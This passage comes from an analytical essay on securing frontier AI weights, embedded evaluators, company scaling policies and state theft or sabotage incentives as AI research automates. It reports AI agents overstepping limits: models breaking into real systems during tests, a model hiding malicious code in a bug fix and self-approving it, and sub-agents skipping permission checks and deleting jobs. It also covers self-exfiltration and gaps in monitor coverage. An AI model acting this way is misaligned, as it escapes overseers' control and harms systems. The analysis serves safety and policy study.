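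| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Information it can't share for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Can evaluators discuss the redactions? | Yes, including whether they were justified | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

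Both sets of terms are better than the terms evaluators accepted a few months earlier. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. After the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they couldn't say independently what OpenAI had redacted. If evaluators can describe a redaction, readers at least know that evidence is missing and how much it matters.

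These arrangements add little to the risk of theft. If evaluators were as likely to be compromised as the staff in Dean's forecast, adding six to 100 insiders would raise the chance of at least one leaker from 39 to 41 percent. CNA reports that companies worry more about evaluators taking secrets to rivals, understandably, since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Precautions can reduce this risk. In the summer test, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and had them use company devices that never left the premises.

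The oversight is weaker than the security. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Zvi notes that Transluce can't publicly share results about internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to check.

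None of the four OpenAI assessments covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Zvi considers checking this the main job of an embedded evaluator. He also reports that three safety researchers believe the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. The company had recently dismissed all three, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

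METR has more freedom at Anthropic, but some critics doubt its independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Yet METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, and its access has made that criticism better informed. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a risk report, along with a draft of an internal review.

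The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require embedded evaluators at some AI companies, or independent tests before a company uses a new model internally. Without such a requirement, a company that came to value secrecy much more, as premise 4 predicts, could end its evaluators' access just when outsiders most needed to know what it was building.

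## How well the assets are protected, and what has been stolen

Leading AI companies guard their model weights well enough to stop most criminals, but probably not a determined intelligence service. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's document, Anthropic designed its defences against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The company doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states exploiting newly discovered software flaws, and says no frontier developer can do so yet. If automated research makes weights much more valuable, as premise 4 holds, these defences are least likely to stop the thieves with the most to gain.

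### RAND's five security levels

The security of model weights is usually measured on a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They described 38 ways to steal weights, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level for each class. A company at level 3 can probably stop attackers of the third class or weaker. The table gives Dean's summaries of the attackers.

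| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Budget, up to | Length of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | $1,000 | Days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled staff | $1 million | Months |
| SL4 | Standard operations by intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | $10 million | A year |
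| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | Several years |

The gap between SL4 and SL5 is large. A top-priority operation can cost a hundred times as much as a standard one and employ ten times as many people. RAND expects even SL5 to stop most such operations, but not all.

RAND listed concrete measures for each security level but warned that they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Google's own framework uses the levels but adopts only their goals, not the measures. Two companies that claim level 3 may therefore have quite different defences.

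Under Dean's more exact definition, a company reaches a level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping an attacker of that class who tries to steal its weights within two months. That probability applies to a single attempt. If ten such attackers tried independently, the chance of stopping them all would be 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. By Dean's figures, more than 100 standard state operations take place worldwide each year, so ten against a single AI company over a few years is plausible.

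### Where the companies stand in 2026

Anthropic's risk report lists ten controls on its model weights, including requiring two people to approve access, allowing only approved software to run, and limiting how much data can leave the company's systems. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six, so readers can't tell which controls have known weaknesses. An earlier plan, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, also included fake model weights as bait for intruders.

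RAND's level 3 includes protection against insiders, but Anthropic's standard excludes sophisticated insiders. So by its own account, Anthropic is probably somewhat below level 3. This agrees with the Financial Times report that put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or slightly below that level in December.

Google recommends its own level, called 2+, for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or with biological and similar weapons. Level 2+ is RAND's level 2 plus protections against insiders and well-funded criminals, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. The framework sets goals but doesn't include the level Google's systems have reached. In 2025 Dean guessed that Google might already be at level 3 while OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2, partly because about 1,000 employees at a start-up like these could work with the weights.

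Outsiders can gain access to a restricted model without obtaining its weights, as an incident in April 2026 showed. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then offering only to selected organisations. The model remained reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out, and says nobody reached the weights or customer data.

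Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect. It is spreading its models over more data centres, run by providers whose security varies, and AI is improving attackers' skills faster than companies are improving their defences. It also argues that stealing the weights becomes more attractive when a company checks its customers more strictly and makes distillation less useful, because this closes off easier ways to obtain its models' abilities. The measures that American agencies recommended in September against Chinese distillation could have this effect.

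Keeping a model off the market closes those routes completely. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos.

### What thieves are known to have taken

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The best-documented theft from a leading AI company took place at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, according to American prosecutors, the engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. He pasted the material into a note-taking app, converted it to PDFs and uploaded it to a personal account. He was also working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded.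 In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

Ding needed no hacking skill because he had legitimate access to the files, and he kept copying them for about a year. The case supports the view that insiders are the main danger to a company's know-how. It is weak evidence about the theft of model weights, because a two-terabyte file is too large to paste into a note-taking app, which is how Ding copied the files.

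Reuters reported around September 30, 2026 that Representative Ro Khanna had written to five AI companies about security. But a single member of Congress can't force a company to answer, and a company whose model weights had been stolen would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no thefts have happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. An owner who does notice may choose to tell only the government, or no one. A state that stole a model would also want to hide the theft, because a developer that discovered it would tighten its defences. Brundage argues that if the public never finds out about a breach, the company may face no consequences and so have less reason to invest in security.

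Suppose someone thinks there is a probability p that a thief has already copied a frontier model, and a probability d that the public would have heard about it. After hearing nothing, the probability of a theft should be

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability that a theft has occurred starts at 30 percent. If a theft would have an 80 percent chance of becoming public, the absence of any report lowers that probability to 8 percent. If the chance of it becoming public is only 20 percent, the probability falls only slightly, to 26 percent. No one knows the true chance that a theft would become public, but I see little reason to think it is high for thefts by a capable state.

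Anthropic's disclosures suggest that it can miss serious failures in its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, it did not notice that its filters against biological misuse were off for all traffic from the companies that provide human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. This was not a theft, and a later review found no worrying misuse.

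The record also mostly covers years when the motive that premise 4 describes was weak. Until 2026, a stolen model would have done little to speed up a thief's AI research, so the motive has been strong for months at most, which is less time than many state operations take.

### How company rules tie security to research automation

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all classify AI research as a dangerous capability in their written rules. They set different thresholds for when it becomes dangerous, and their promised responses differ even more.

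| Company | Capability that triggers the rule | Security called for |
|---|---|---|
| Google | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates | Level 3 |
| Google | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | Level 4, if the whole field adopts it |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
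| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" AI self-improvement | Security controls at High; safeguards during development at Critical |

Google reasons that a thief with a model that accelerates AI research could build stronger models, so the theft could have lasting effects on society's ability to adapt to AI and govern it. Google still stops at level 3 because it expects the acceleration to come from several models and the software that connects them, and a thief who takes only the weights gets only part of that. Once a model can fully automate the research, a thief with enough chips might quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities, and Google thinks level 4 is then justified even though it would hinder innovation.

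In the first version of its framework (2024), Google worried mainly that mishandling such a model would help dangerous AI spread to malicious actors. The 2026 version keeps that concern and puts more weight on speed, since society may have no effective defence against AI that improves very quickly. This change resembles the move from premise 5, about who gets the capability, to premise 2, about how much a given amount of time is worth.

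A model meets Google's lower threshold only when it "has been used" to accelerate progress, so the valuable model already exists before the rule applies. Google sets earlier alert thresholds to deal with this problem, but those alerts would have to come very early if better security takes a year to build.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. If compute triples in a normal year and better methods triple its effect, the gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. In July Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, no matter how much faster research is than it would be without AI. This exclusion is odd for someone worried about theft, because a stolen model that made research three times as fast would be just as useful to the thief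 whether or not the leader's overall progress was slowing.

At this threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that stealing its weights would not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It suggests this would take security roughly in line with SL4. But on RAND's scale, SL4 stops the standard operations of leading states, not their top-priority ones, and a state would surely give top priority to stealing an automated AI researcher. Anthropic responds that countries bound by a credible safety regime need not count as threats to each other's weights. Without such a regime, SL4 would not meet Anthropic's goal.

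Anthropic doesn't promise to reach even SL4 on its own. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced this with recommendations for the industry and separate plans for itself, arguing that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace of AI development. Its own plans include ambitious security research projects and detailed logs of all important AI development work, which AI would search for signs of spying.

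Anthropic still makes two conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that only it has, or will soon have, a model over the threshold, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match them or delay. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to skimp on security.

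Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the result a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is less critical. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Both views have merit. When Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, the policy did not require it to have SL4 in place.

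Anthropic has also changed its view on whether theft matters to the dangers of automated AI research. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, partly because it thought those dangers generally didn't depend on stolen weights. The danger it had in mind was AI systems sabotaging the company from inside. In its 2026 recommendations, it treats theft and sabotage as separate dangers and calls for protection against both.

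OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets its Critical threshold for self-improvement much higher. It requires fully automated AI research, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI would need safeguards while it was still developing such a model, but it didn't specify them, according to an outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The company says fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, Business Today reports in *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

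OpenAI's Astra model has already reached the Critical level in another category, cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By then, the company had begun rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but none for AI research.

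### What forecasters and security specialists expect

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* has the leading American company at security level 2 until 2026. The company then moves to level 3 because its models have begun to speed up research and its six-month lead over China matters more. The hard part of this move is restricting the fast connections out of its data centres. In the forecast, China steals the company's Agent-2 model in early 2027, and the company then reaches level 4 with the government's help. Dean estimates that going from level 3 to level 5 would take about a year, even as a top government priority.

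He expects China to reach level 5 a few months sooner, although it starts with less reason to care about security because developers that publish their weights have little to guard. Once China merges its AI companies and fears American sabotage, it can concentrate its work in one development zone, while American data centres are far apart.

In the forecast, methods are harder to protect, and the leading American company doesn't reach level 5 protection for them until 2028. Dean thought a fairly amateurish thief in 2025 might get important insights by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000. He also expected the share of key American staff who leak to the other side to double to a peak of 1 percent in 2026.

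Some of these estimates draw on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. Respondents strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. They also agreed that companies would probably need government help to reach level 5. There was a weaker consensus that reaching it would take more than six months even with the highest level of government support. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried about AI theft than other security professionals, so the polls are better evidence of what specialists believe than of how likely these outcomes are. A model stolen before 2030 also might not be able to automate research.

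### Whether anyone can protect weights from a leading state

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, uses the term "security doomer" for people who think that developers can't protect AI from the most capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He takes the view seriously. Chinese hackers stole millions of security-clearance applications from the American government, and the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's closely guarded uranium plant at Natanz in an operation that reportedly cost about a billion dollars. AI systems also depend on much outside hardware and software, any of which might have a flaw.

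Security also slows research. Brundage thinks a measure that halved a company's research speed would be untenable, because no leading company is more than a few months ahead. A company with a six-month lead that slowed to half its rivals' pace would lose its lead in a year. Some traditional measures, such as requiring security clearances for all staff, could also drive out the researchers who give a company its lead.

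Brundage suspects that guarding most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, and would concentrate instead on protecting the weights, which almost nobody has to handle directly. Researchers and customers can query a model, and even retrain it, through an interface that never gives them the file. He compares weights to the private keys that secure internet traffic. Billions of people rely on these, and a few of the keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe.

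In Brundage's plan, several people have to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre. Equipment at both ends of each cable lets through only certain kinds of data, up to a daily limit, and anything unusual gets a careful review. Guards and cameras protect the building, and the chips themselves keep the weights encrypted. In early 2025, when he was writing, the chip features needed for this encryption did not work at the scale of production models, and nobody had tested them enough to trust them against serious attackers. He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing these features.

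How well a limit on outgoing data works depends on how much other data the data centre sends out. To copy a two-terabyte model in two months, a thief needs an average of about three megabits a second, less than streaming a high-definition film uses. A company can notice that on a connection that should carry almost nothing, but it is much harder to notice when the same data centre serves customers. OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens a day would come to roughly 40 terabytes of text. If a twentieth of that went to customers, the company would legitimately send out as much data every day as the thief needs in total. The thief would still have to disguise the weights as ordinary answers, which is why Brundage wants to check the type of data as well as the amount. A model kept secret and used only for internal research is easier to protect, because its data centre has little reason to send data out.

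Brundage's standard for success is that stealing a model should cost much more than building it again. Automated research makes that standard too low, because theft also saves time. If progress is ten times as fast as before, a rival six months behind is five years behind at the old pace. A state that could afford the training run might still pay far more than the cost of training to steal the model and avoid that delay.

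That is the best argument for having SL5 in place by the time AI makes research ten times as fast, but the deadline would be hard to meet. In the accelerating example based on Chan and colleagues' model, research goes from twice to ten times its starting pace in about seven and a half months. Dean's work would take a year, so the government could not finish it in time even if it started on the day the pace doubled. There may be more time than the example suggests, because people still do much of Anthropic's research, so its recent doubling is not equivalent to the one in the example. But a company that waits for a clear sign of a tenfold speed-up will almost certainly be too late.

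Brundage also wants very strong protection for a few models, and wants work on it to start early, so the two sides disagree mostly about protecting research methods. Full SL5 for everything a company knows would require isolated sites and tight control of staff, while the company still needs hundreds of people to talk to each other. SL5 for the weights of one internal model seems much more achievable, though no one has yet shown that it would stop a billion-dollar operation. Automation also raises the value of weights more than that of methods.

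### AI as burglar and as guard

RAND wrote its security levels in 2024, when skilled attackers were scarce and expensive. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. A typical run with the newer model cost $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No one was defending the network, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and OpenAI's safeguards were off.

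On RAND's scale, an attacker with $168 to spend is an amateur. The levels still make sense as goals because they are defined by the type of attacker, but the measures that stopped each type in 2024 may not stop the same type with AI help. A company could therefore fall from level 3 to level 2 even if its defenses stay the same.

Most attackers can't yet use a model like Astra without its safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, so a comparable model may be free to download by spring or summer 2027. States may develop their own sooner.

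AI developers have an unusual advantage as defenders because they can protect their networks with their best models before anyone else has them. OpenAI expects AI to do most of its security work soon, including continuously simulating attacks on its research systems. Google uses a similar argument for recommending only level 2+ security for models that are good at hacking. It thinks defenders can automate too, so stronger security probably isn't worth the extra cost.

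That argument is weaker for a model that can do AI research. If a thief steals a hacking model, other organisations can use AI to repair their software, but no software repair can stop a rival from using a stolen model for research. AI is also better at finding flaws in code than at finding a bribed technician. If companies fix most of their software, I expect states to turn to insiders and hardware suppliers, where Dean and the RAND specialists already saw the greatest difficulty.

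Defence also takes time and chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it monitors. If monitoring added that much to the compute for AI researchers and nothing to the compute for experiments, a company with a fixed stock of chips could run about 17 percent fewer AI researchers. By Greenblatt's formula, its software progress would slow by about 10 percent. A company with a six-month lead could sustain that for several years before losing the lead, and the slowdown is far smaller than the 50 percent Brundage considers untenable.

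### Models that get out without a thief

OpenAI introduced these measures because of its own agents, not a spy. An agent that escapes from a test environment usually hasn't taken its weights with it, so it still runs on the developer's chips and the developer can shut it down. Dean calls the more serious case self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to computers outside the buildings where its developer meant to keep it. Someone else might then find and use the copy, or it might keep running with nobody in charge.

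The known incidents are of the less serious kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, because an outside contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. In a separate test in late July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave several models internet access and ran the same challenge 122 times. The models acted against real targets in ten of those runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for a public software project, then used a second account to approve its own change.

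Like any thief, a model trying to copy itself would need access to its weights, a way to send them out and somewhere to run them. Google points out that limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access help against both. But the model has an advantage over most thieves because it already works inside the network, often with permission to run code, and it may be a better hacker than most of the staff. It is, in effect, the sophisticated insider that Anthropic's security standard does not cover. Companies will have many more such insiders as they automate more of their research.

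Monitoring every agent is difficult. Anthropic's monitors check a quarter of the important actions that its common coding agents take, but only 0.2 percent of the other internal traffic in which models use tools. All the hacking incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating came from this other traffic. If the sampling is random, there is an 82 percent chance that the monitors check none of the actions of an agent that takes 100 actions in this traffic.

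In another case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. It found out only because the jobs were gone, and might not have noticed if an agent had copied a file instead.

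## How rival states might respond: theft, sabotage or agreement

A state that expects a rival's AI research to accelerate can steal the rival's model, try to catch up with its own researchers, attack the rival's data centres, threaten to attack them, or offer a deal. Premise 4 is that the incentives to steal and to pre-empt both grow as research speeds up. For states, these incentives partly compete, because a government that can steal what it needs has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres.

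### When a follower steals, bargains or attacks

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice can shift. Losses are in points, on a scale where a war between great powers would cost the follower 100. V is what the follower loses if the leader's research accelerates and the follower never catches up, and p is the chance that it catches up through its own research. If it relies on that research alone, its expected loss is

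(1 − p) × V

Each of the other options reduces this loss but has a cost of its own:

- Theft halves the loss, because the thief gets the model but not the leader's chips. It costs 1 point in likely retaliation and takes six months.
- A threat of sabotage removes a quarter of the loss, because the leader may not believe it. It works at once and carries a 2 percent chance of war, which costs 2 points.
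- Sabotage removes three quarters of the loss and takes a month. It carries a 10 percent chance of war, which costs 10 points.
- A deal removes 60 percent of the loss, allowing for some cheating. It costs 2 points in limits on the follower's own AI and takes a year to reach.

The follower knows all these numbers and chooses the single option with the lowest expected loss. An option is useless if it can't be completed before the acceleration becomes unstoppable.

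In the table's first column, V is 10, p is 90 percent and the follower has two years. Each later column keeps the previous changes and adds one more.

| Option | Starting case | Lead worth more (V = 40) | Harder to catch up (p = 50%) | Three months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch up alone | **1** | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Steal | 1.5 | **3** | 11 | Too late |
| Threaten | 2.75 | 5 | 17 | 17 |
| Sabotage | 10.25 | 11 | 15 | **15** |
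| Negotiate | 2.4 | 3.6 | **10** | Too late |

When the lead becomes more valuable, theft becomes the follower's best choice, as premise 4 implies. When catching up also becomes harder, a deal is slightly better than theft. With three months left, the follower has no time for either and attacks.

Small changes can alter the result. If sabotage carried a 15 percent chance of war, the follower would do better to threaten. Real governments also have to guess at these numbers, and they can steal and negotiate at the same time. But the example separates two effects of faster research that premise 4 combines. Faster research makes a lead more valuable, which favours theft, and leaves less time, which favours force.

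### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known plan for managing this danger is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. If every state expected this, they argue, none would try to gain such dominance.

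Rival states might deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. This is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Sabotage might begin with covert interference that spoils training runs. It could go as far as strikes on chips and power supplies, as Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate.

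The plan's other two parts are non-proliferation, in which states keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and competition, in which they keep using AI to strengthen their economies and militaries but don't seek a monopoly.

The plan is mainly meant to deter automated research. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) discuss an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight. They argue that this would alarm even the leader's allies, who would also suffer if nobody could control the result. On this view, a rival has a reason to intervene even if it trusts the leader's intentions.

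### Would the threat work?

The threat works only if rivals notice an acceleration in time. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe this evidence until they saw other intelligence. The article doubts that AI will offer any equivalent of those filters. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that the plan underestimates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

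Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because of its energy use, construction, supply chains and staff. These would probably reveal that the project exists, but they might not show how fast its research is going. A software intelligence explosion needs no new chips, so a data centre could look much the same from outside whether research inside it was going twice or ten times as fast as before. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's data and staff, could give only a wide range for the speed-up there. To find out, a foreign government would probably need a spy inside the company, and a spy with that much access might also be able to steal the research.

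Rivals also have to agree on what counts as going too far. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a key assumption that rivals can detect and interrupt some level of progress early enough to prevent the dangerous AI that would follow. The automation of AI research offers no obvious level at which to act. Claude took over more of Anthropic's research month by month, and no single day stands out as the one on which to attack. In November, Anthropic's own threshold allowed one answer to the public, about its newest model, and a different answer to investors, about the company. Both answers could be defended, so hostile governments would struggle to agree on whether a rival had crossed such a threshold.

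A limit on training compute would be easier to check but would not cover progress in software. A ban on unsupervised AI research would address the danger more directly, but someone would have to monitor the research to enforce it. In the accelerating example based on Chan and colleagues' model, most of the gap opens in the last few months, so the evidence would be ambiguous until it was nearly too late. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, examines whether this ambiguous period is more dangerous than the race itself.

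An attack can stop a training run much more easily than it can get rid of a finished model because, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Even with a finished model, the leader would still need its chips for research. By Greenblatt's formula, an attacker would have to destroy 60 percent of them to cut the leader's multiplier from 10 to 4. That would probably require open attacks on several sites, because cyberattacks alone may do as little damage as they do in *AI 2027*.

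Security against theft can make this kind of attack easier. Katzke and Futerman point out that extreme security tends to concentrate a project in one place, where a single strike could destroy it.

The hardest condition to judge is whether sabotage would lead to wider fighting. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a state uses sabotage preventively, so it has to act on a forecast that may be wrong. Katzke and Futerman worry that a government might believe it could keep a small attack from escalating. An attack that seems unlikely to start a nuclear war is more tempting for that reason. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from Geopolitics of AGI, adds that great powers facing a comparable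 shift in power have sometimes started preventive wars.

Wildeford rejects the plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis also argue that powerful states may lack the foresight to act against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree and expect national security agencies to understand the stakes. They are probably right about that, now that company leaders discuss the danger in public. But a government can understand the stakes and still not know how fast a rival's software is improving. The threat of sabotage may discourage a conspicuous national project, but it seems much weaker against a company that gradually automates its research in data centres it already owns.

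### Whether theft can keep the peace

Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for a country that races ahead. Its rivals may keep pace if they can spy on its AI project, and may attack the project if they can't.

In the payoff example, suppose the follower has spies inside the leader's company before the last three months begin, so that theft is still possible. It then expects to lose 11 points if it steals and 15 if it sabotages, so it steals. But if the leader improves its security so that theft removes less than 30 percent of the follower's loss instead of half, sabotage becomes the better choice. A leader that neglects security until the last few months may therefore cause the follower to switch from theft to sabotage. Good security from the start carries less of this risk, because the follower still has time to negotiate.

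Stealing the leader's model makes a follower less inclined to attack only if the follower has enough chips to use the model to keep up. Theft may also give the follower a new reason to attack. With a copy of the best model, it could disable the leader's data centres and take the lead itself. The payoff example leaves out this gain.

The leading state may also react badly to theft. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in all their war games. Players who had neglected security often learned late in the game that their lead might be worthless. In a real crisis, a government that discovered this might retaliate when it had the least time to think. The games can't show how often states would steal, because players risk nothing, but they do show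 that theft is an obvious move to people in that position.

A leader also can't easily let one rival state steal its model weights while keeping everyone else out. In theory, RAND's SL3 would do this, because it is supposed to stop terrorists but not leading intelligence agencies. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that AI may change the expertise needed to steal weights, and a terrorist group with a good hacking model might soon get past SL3 too.

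### Does a leader that expects theft slow down?

Critics of the AI race argue in Lawfare that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because they quickly copy, distil and reverse-engineer the leader's work. A leader that expects this gains less from each advance. But a rival that has caught up is also a bigger threat to the leader's position, which might make the leader go faster.

A model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (*Racing to Ruin*, 2026) helps separate these effects. In the model, two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. Each step raises a firm's own profits, lowers its rival's and adds to the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk disappears once both have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

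In one version, a firm at technology level x competes for a prize that grows as e^(bx). If its rival is at level y, its share of the prize is

e^(cx) / (e^(cx) + e^(cy))

A firm continues while the proportional gain from going further exceeds the risk of disaster. At level t, that gain is b + c/(e^(ct) + 1) if the rival is stuck at zero, and b + c/2 if the rival is also at t. The model doesn't include theft, but if a thief copied every advance at once, the leader's share would stay at one half however far it went, and the gain would be only b.

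The table uses one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative cases, with b = 0.3, c = 1 and a risk of 0.2 × e^(0.4t).

| The rival's position | Level at which the leader stops | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at the start | 1.9 | 44% |
| Level after one early theft, then independent | 3.5 | 78% |
| Copies every advance at once | 1.0 | 22% |

A single theft makes the race much more dangerous, because it creates a close competitor that can pull ahead. Constant copying makes the race safer, because the leader can't extend its lead by taking more risk. The percentages come from made-up inputs and mean little by themselves, but their order follows from the structure of the model. A one-off theft of weights resembles the second row, while an insider who regularly passes on new methods comes closer to the third.

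These results assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Both may race until disaster strikes if they find out too slowly, or if each thinks the other is probably the type that never stops. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes in the newsletter *Import AI 468* that a slowdown needs both trust and ways to verify what rivals are doing. But at moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first.

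### The comparison with the Soviet bomb

The Soviet theft of American atomic secrets is the usual precedent for one state stealing another's decisive technology. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) note that the Soviet test benefited from extensive espionage and that Britain, which tested third, had formally taken part in the Manhattan Project.

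Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building an atomic bomb. Britain's experience suggests that spying didn't save more because knowing how to build a bomb doesn't provide the reactors, uranium or industry needed. Britain had legitimate access to much of the same work and still tested three years after the Soviet Union. Similarly, knowing how to build an AI system doesn't provide the chips. If AI research were ten times as fast, stolen work that would have saved one or two years at the ordinary pace would save five to ten weeks.

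A stolen AI model is more valuable than a stolen bomb design in several ways. Soviet spies brought home descriptions of a weapon that Soviet engineers still had to build, whereas a file of weights is the finished product and can be copied perfectly. Unlike a bomb design, a model that can do AI research can also work on its own successor. And a thief can use a model in secret indefinitely, while the Soviet Union eventually had to test its bomb, which revealed that it had one.

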